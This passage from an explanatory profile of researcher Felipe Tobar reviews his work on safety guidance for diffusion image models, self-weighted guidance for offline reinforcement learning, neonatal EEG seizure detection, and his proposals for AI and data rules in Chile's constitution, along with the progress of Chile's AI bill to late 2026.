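Carvajal Reyes and colleagues admit that a user with enough expertise could switch the correction off, which is a serious problem for a model that people can download and run themselves. They suggest fine-tuning the model to follow the corrected path by itself, although that would leave less freedom to change the banned concepts later. They also accept that leaving safety to one simple outside classifier may look naive. They reply that it still reduced the number of risky images, and that developers should combine it with other safeguards at every stage, from training to use. This seems right given the results, but they did not test any combination.

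Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safety Collides* that combining safeguards can make them less effective. They studied Safe Latent Diffusion, an existing method that uses the diffusion model's own noise estimates to steer images away from a list of harmful keywords. On sexual prompts, plain Stable Diffusion produced harmful images 67.2% of the time. Steering away from sexual content reduced this to 3.2%, but steering away from all seven harm categories at once only reduced it to 48.8%. Steering away from hate alone raised it to 72.4%. The steering directions for different harms can conflict, and averaging them then partly cancels the one relevant to the prompt.

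Xiang and colleagues' method checks at each step which category best matches the direction in which the prompt is taking the image, and steers away from only that category. They report rates of harmful images up to 15.4% lower than with existing methods. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues had already used a similar approach. Their multi-concept version follows only the highest-scoring concept, because they found this worked better than averaging them all.

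The conflict between harms might also explain why the filter's concepts did so badly on Q16, but the evidence is mixed. When Xiang and colleagues steered violent prompts away from sexual content, the harmful rate fell from 52.8% to 26.4%.

### Self-weighted guidance

Tobar has also used diffusion models to choose actions. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out. This is useful in robotics and healthcare, where a bad experiment can be expensive or dangerous. The usual approach is to copy the recorded behaviour but favour the actions that worked well:

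π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) w(s, a)

Here μ(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s in the record, w(s, a) is a weight that is higher for better actions, and π is the improved policy. If a robot in the record turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, and turning right has four times the weight, the improved policy turns each way half the time.

A diffusion model can learn μ, but to sample from π it also has to know, while the action is still noisy, what weight the finished action is likely to have. Other methods train a second neural network for this. Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar (2025), in *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead attach the weight to the action as one more number and train a single diffusion model on the pair. When the model predicts the finished pair, it predicts the weight too. If z is the noisy pair and ŵ(z) is that predicted weight,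 the score for the improved policy is

∇log p(z) = ∇log q(z) + ∇log ŵ(z)

where q is the distribution of the recorded pairs and p is the distribution after weighting. The first term comes from the noise estimate, and the second pushes the action towards a higher weight. The formula is exact for a perfectly trained model. This is because the model's prediction is the average of all the finished pairs that could lie behind z, so its last entry is exactly the average weight that the calculation needs.

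Self-weighted guidance is similar to safe sampling. Both methods predict the finished result at each step and follow the gradient of a value assigned to that prediction. Safe sampling steers towards a lower harm score from an outside model, while self-weighted guidance steers towards a higher weight predicted by the diffusion model itself. Tagle and colleagues suggest also using their method for controllable image generation.

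They tested self-weighted guidance on D4RL, a standard set of simulated tasks in which 0 is the score of random actions and 100 that of an expert. It averaged 75.1 on guiding a four-legged robot through mazes, 70.4 on turning a pen with a robotic hand and 67.4 on kitchen tasks. IQL, an established method that doesn't use diffusion, scored 63.0, 54.4 and 53.3. On basic movement, however, self-weighted guidance scored 75.5 and IQL 76.9. They discount those tasks because many methods already do well on them, but that doesn't explain why theirs scored lower than IQL.

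The abstract overstates the method's performance by calling it on par with the state of the art. D-DICE, the strongest rival, averaged 90.6 on movement, 83.0 in the mazes and 84.1 with the pen. Later, the paper more accurately presents the method as trading some performance for simpler training. Training is only partly simpler, since the program still has to learn the weights before it can train the diffusion model. Computing the extra gradient also slows down sampling.

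### Gender bias, newborn seizures and manatees

Tobar's applied projects are more unevenly documented. According to his Imperial College London homepage, *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* accepted "Using language models to detect and reduce gender bias in university forum messages" in August 2025. The homepage gives no data or results. The subject resembles that of his Google-funded project on gender equality at Universidad de Chile's engineering school, so the messages may well have come from the school.

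More is known about the work on newborns. Seizures can harm a baby's brain, and specialists usually find them by reading through EEG recordings, which is slow and prone to error. AC3E's *Chilean scientist obtains important award from Google* describes the aim of the project, which Tobar ran with the student Victor Caro, as a program that spots abrupt changes in the EEG and alerts staff while the seizure is happening. (AC3E is a Chilean engineering research centre where Tobar was also a researcher.)

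*Modeling Neonatal EEG Using Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2022) applies Tobar and Parra's 2017 kernel to detecting seizures in newborns. The kernel's frequencies and delays should change when a seizure begins, so the researchers fitted it to real EEG recordings from newborns and used the fitted parameters to classify stretches as seizure or not. The kernel did better than other common ones at classifying seizures and filling in missing data. But the researchers validated the detector patient by patient, and a hospital would need one that works on babies whose recordings weren't used to train it. Tobar's second Google award for the project, in 2022, was for making the detectors more general and easier to interpret.

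The manatee project, which Google funded in 2023, aimed to use machine learning to understand and protect marine mammals in Latin America and the Caribbean. The data probably included underwater sound, since Tobar's student worked on manatee calls. His web CV at Imperial College London lists the project's title but no findings.

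## What has he said about AI in Chile and its regulation?

Tobar set out his views on AI policy most fully in a short paper, *Inteligencia artificial y datos en la nueva Constitución*. It was part of a series that his faculty at Universidad de Chile prepared to advise the elected convention that was writing a new constitution for Chile. He argued that the state should regulate AI and also help Chileans develop their own.

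The paper is undated and marked "BORRADOR" (draft). Tobar cites the national AI policy of October 2021, so he finished the paper after that. *Territorio, ciudad y movilidad en la nueva Constitución*, a companion paper by Huneeus, Munizaga and Texido, addresses its recommendations to the convention, which presented its final text on 4 July 2022. The best guess is late 2021, because Tobar writes that countries have had AI policies for four years, counting from Canada's in 2017, and IDIA's news page lists a faculty event on AI, cities and the constitution soon after the launch of the national policy. He therefore probably wrote the paper before he became IDIA's director in May 2022.

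### The argument

Tobar defines AI as a machine's ability to do things that would require intelligence in a person. A robot arm that solves a Rubik's cube counts because it has to plan moves and compare their possible results, but an automatic door does not, because a sensor simply triggers a motor. This distinction would be difficult for a regulator to apply, because a credit-scoring formula may be just a sum and still help decide who gets a mortgage. Tobar himself gives mortgage lending as an example of a use that risks discrimination.

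His case for regulation starts from Chilean society, which he describes as deeply unequal, with a state that does not guarantee education, health, housing or pensions. AI could make this worse by concentrating power and preserving existing biases. The technology is also new, and people can use it without understanding it, so nobody yet knows all its effects. He thinks that with proper rules it could instead help build a fairer and less centralised country.

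He considered the national AI policy inadequate for this. It covered the right subjects, but as a road map it guaranteed neither the development of AI nor its regulation. (The draft calls the policy's recommendations "no facultativas", or not optional, but he evidently meant that they were not binding.)

In the economic part of his argument, Tobar compares data with minerals. Data are a "crude" material, much of whose value comes from the technology that extracts information from them. Chile has long exported its natural resources and bought back finished products. Tobar warns that it could do the same with AI by sending data and trained professionals abroad and paying for the services that others build with them. The dean of his faculty had made a similar case for founding IDIA.

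The comparison with minerals is only partly right. A country that sells copper no longer has it, but it can share data and still use them. Chile instead stands to lose the income and expertise from building the services. It also cannot realistically compete with the largest companies in training general-purpose models. The Ministerio de Ciencia says the current national policy has the more modest aim of depending less on foreign technology and adapting models to local data and language.

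### What he recommended

Tobar said data privacy is probably the minimum that Chile needs to regulate. He thought the rules should settle who owns data, especially personal data, and how others may use part of it without taking over the owner's rights. He wanted the state to recognise the principles of purpose, consent, quality and security, meaning that an organisation should collect data for a stated reason and with permission, and keep it accurate and safe. He also wanted everyone to have easier access to data that really is public.

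He also proposes that the state ensure that the methods behind sensitive decisions are fair, so that they do not repeat unjust practices or create new ones, and interpretable when the decisions irreversibly affect people's lives. He applies this to private companies as well, and mentions banking, retail and medicine.

Tobar's recommendations on adoption are less specific. He expects automation to make many jobs unnecessary, and thinks inequality could grow depending on how fast this happens. He says people need opportunities to benefit from AI, but does not propose particular measures such as retraining or income support. He is clearer about schools, which he says should teach scientific and technological literacy as they already teach computer skills. He also thinks public services should use data analysis to serve people better and improve conditions for their staff.

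To promote AI, he asks the state to help small businesses, educational institutions and individuals start using it. He suggests competitive grants, incentives for new companies, international networks, regional alliances and public outreach. His last group of recommendations, on research, says Chile should develop AI and not just consume it responsibly, which means supporting theory and applications together. He includes the humanities and philosophy because he thinks technical research alone cannot explain what AI does to a society.

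### Do such rules belong in a constitution?

Tobar notes that other countries had dealt with AI through policies and regulation rather than their constitutions. The best reason to put AI in the constitution is his own complaint about Chile's national policy, that a government can rewrite it whenever it likes. A constitutional right would bind later governments too.

Data protection fits this reasoning well. Tobar wanted the constitution to state the principles and ordinary law to define their exact limits, but the principles would apply even if Congress never passed such a law. At the start of the constitutional process, Bits de Ciencia asked Chilean academics and professionals for its *Muro de expresión* which digital matters a new constitution should include. Most of the 14 printed replies mentioned privacy or personal data, and one pointed out that Chile already protected personal data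 in this way. Only Marcelo Aliaga of Universidad de Talca named AI. He wanted a minimal text with explicit procedures for updating it.

Grants and business incentives fit much less well in a constitution. They depend on budgets, and a government needs to be able to change them when they fail. Huneeus and colleagues said which rights and institutions the constitution should recognise, but Tobar seldom separates what belongs there from what an ordinary law or a ministry could do. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) conclude that the state's commitment to promote AI in Chile's later AI bill has no concrete legal force, because the bill does not explain how the state would do it. A constitutional promise to promote AI would have the same weakness.

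Detailed rules would also have become outdated quickly. The convention finished its work almost five months before the release of ChatGPT. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, was also written without generative AI in mind, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. A short article on data rights and automated decisions could have remained relevant, but most of Tobar's list would have been better left to ordinary law.

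None of it took effect through a constitution. The convention's draft had 388 articles, according to Semanario Local, and voters rejected it on 4 September 2022. An expert commission and a Constitutional Council then wrote a second draft, which Tenemos que Hablar de Chile's *Proyecto de nueva Constitución* (2023) summarises. Voters rejected this draft too in December 2023, so Chile kept its existing constitution.

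### What can "interpretable" require?

Tobar does not define "interpretable", and the word can mean very different things. Suppose a bank approves a mortgage when

2 × income − 3 × missed payments ≥ 5

with income in millions of pesos a month. Someone who earns 4 million and has missed two payments scores 2, so the bank refuses. With one missed payment the score would be 5 and the bank would approve. Anyone can follow this decision from start to finish.

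A large neural network may have billions of weights, and researchers can explain only parts of what it computes. If the law required people to be able to follow every step, banks and hospitals could not use such a model for sensitive decisions at all. Amunátegui and colleagues, two lawyers and a mathematician at Chile's Catholic University, think that this is too much to ask. They propose that people should have a right to an intelligible account of the reasons when a public institution's AI system makes a prediction or recommendation about them. They recommend four conditions from earlier work:

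- The system provides evidence or reasons for its result.
- The person receiving the explanation can understand it.
- The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached the result.
- The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough.

The condition about correctness is the hardest for a neural network to meet. A language model can give a reason for a decision that sounds convincing but has little to do with the computation behind it. Amunátegui and colleagues also mention counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. These are easier to produce because the bank only has to change the applicant's details and run the model again. But several changes might reverse the same decision. If either one fewer missed payment or a different address would have led to approval, the bank could report only the missed payment.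 An independent audit could catch this by testing many applications.

Tobar limits his requirement to decisions with irreversible effects, which makes a strict reading of it more reasonable. There is a good case for insisting on a simple formula when it predicts almost as well as a neural network. But if the neural network predicts much better, as it may in medicine, a strict rule could lead to deaths, and tests and audits would be a better safeguard.

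Interpretability does not guarantee fairness either. A bank could add a penalty for living in a poor district, and the formula would be just as easy to read. Tobar was right to ask for both interpretability and fairness, though he does not say how to measure fairness. Two plausible measures are equal approval rates and equal error rates across two groups, but a system often cannot satisfy both.

He returned to the subject at Congreso Futuro, a public science conference in Chile. IDIA announced that his talk there, "Construyendo Algoritmos más justos" ("Building fairer algorithms"), would take place on 18 January 2024.

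### AI and the environment

In November 2025 Tobar and 28 co-authors published *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a report on using AI in research on climate, nature and society (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025). The report draws on expert discussions and an AI-assisted review of more than 8,500 publications, and covers eight areas, including oceans, fresh water, cities and collective decisions. The group concluded that AI could greatly speed up this research and help people make better environmental decisions, but also warned about bias, unequal access and AI's own environmental footprint.

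The chapter on risks, by Segun, Galaz and Schewenius, complicates Tobar's earlier contrast between natural and intellectual resources. AI needs electricity, cooling water and minerals, and discarded equipment can release lead, mercury and cadmium. Segun, Galaz and Schewenius warn that building more data centres could increase conflicts over water, land and rare earths. A country that moved from mining to AI would therefore still depend on natural resources. Tobar does not discuss this problem in his constitutional paper.

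The report calls responsible uses of AI in sustainability research "an urgent necessity". Google DeepMind employed two of its authors and paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design. Tobar disclosed that he had received funding from Google Research between 2020 and 2024. Google had an interest in a favourable conclusion, though that doesn't make the report's conclusions wrong.

### Chile's AI bill

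In 2024 Chile acted on what Tobar had called the minimum by passing Law 21.719, which regulates the use of personal data and creates an agency to protect them. The ministry also updated the national AI policy that year, and one of the policy's aims was a comprehensive legal framework for AI. Tobar had criticised the road map for guaranteeing nothing, but it did lead towards legislation.

President Gabriel Boric's government announced an AI bill in May 2024. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) explains that the bill followed the European Union in dividing uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban uses with unacceptable risk, such as sexual deepfakes that exploit children. A program that screens job applicants would be high-risk, a public-service chatbot would have limited risk, and a film recommender would have no evident risk.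 Companies would classify their own systems instead of getting approval before selling them, and the new data agency would punish violations. The Chamber of Deputies combined the bill with one from 2023 and removed a planned technical council. The version that reached the Senate had 18 permanent articles, down from 32.

Amunátegui and colleagues compare a general AI law to a "framework law" for electricity or mathematics. The same chatbot poses different risks in customer service and in surgery, so they would amend each sector's laws and let its existing regulator enforce them. They also doubt that the data agency would have enough money for its new duties. However, they want stricter rules for the state, which would have to audit and register an AI system before using it to allocate benefits. Supporters of a general law answer that existing rules leave gaps between sectors. In *Ley de IA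 en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) asks for a governance model that protects people and builds Chile's own AI capabilities. Tobar has the same two aims in his paper, but he does not say whether he would prefer one law or several.

The government of José Antonio Kast, Boric's successor, wants a different bill. In August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's version "incongruente" (inconsistent) and preferred the approaches of the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Singapore has no law that regulates AI directly and relies on guidance and rules for particular sectors. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026), experts warned that the challenge would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Lincolao's draft then met technical, legal and financial objections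 within the government, including to a tax break that would let technology firms write off 100% of their investments early, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

The Senate's science and technology committee waited for a replacement text from the government that did not arrive. In early November 2026 the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle, leaving it ready for a vote by the full Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* gives 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments, including the government's. The bill would set stricter duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order, where many of the sensitive decisions that worried Tobar take place. In July the Chamber had approved in principle a separate bill on deepfakes, with 128 votes in favour.

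Chile still had no general AI law in late November. El Mostrador's *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a column in favour of regulation, points out that no common rules require anyone to audit high-risk systems or disclose when one has influenced a public decision.
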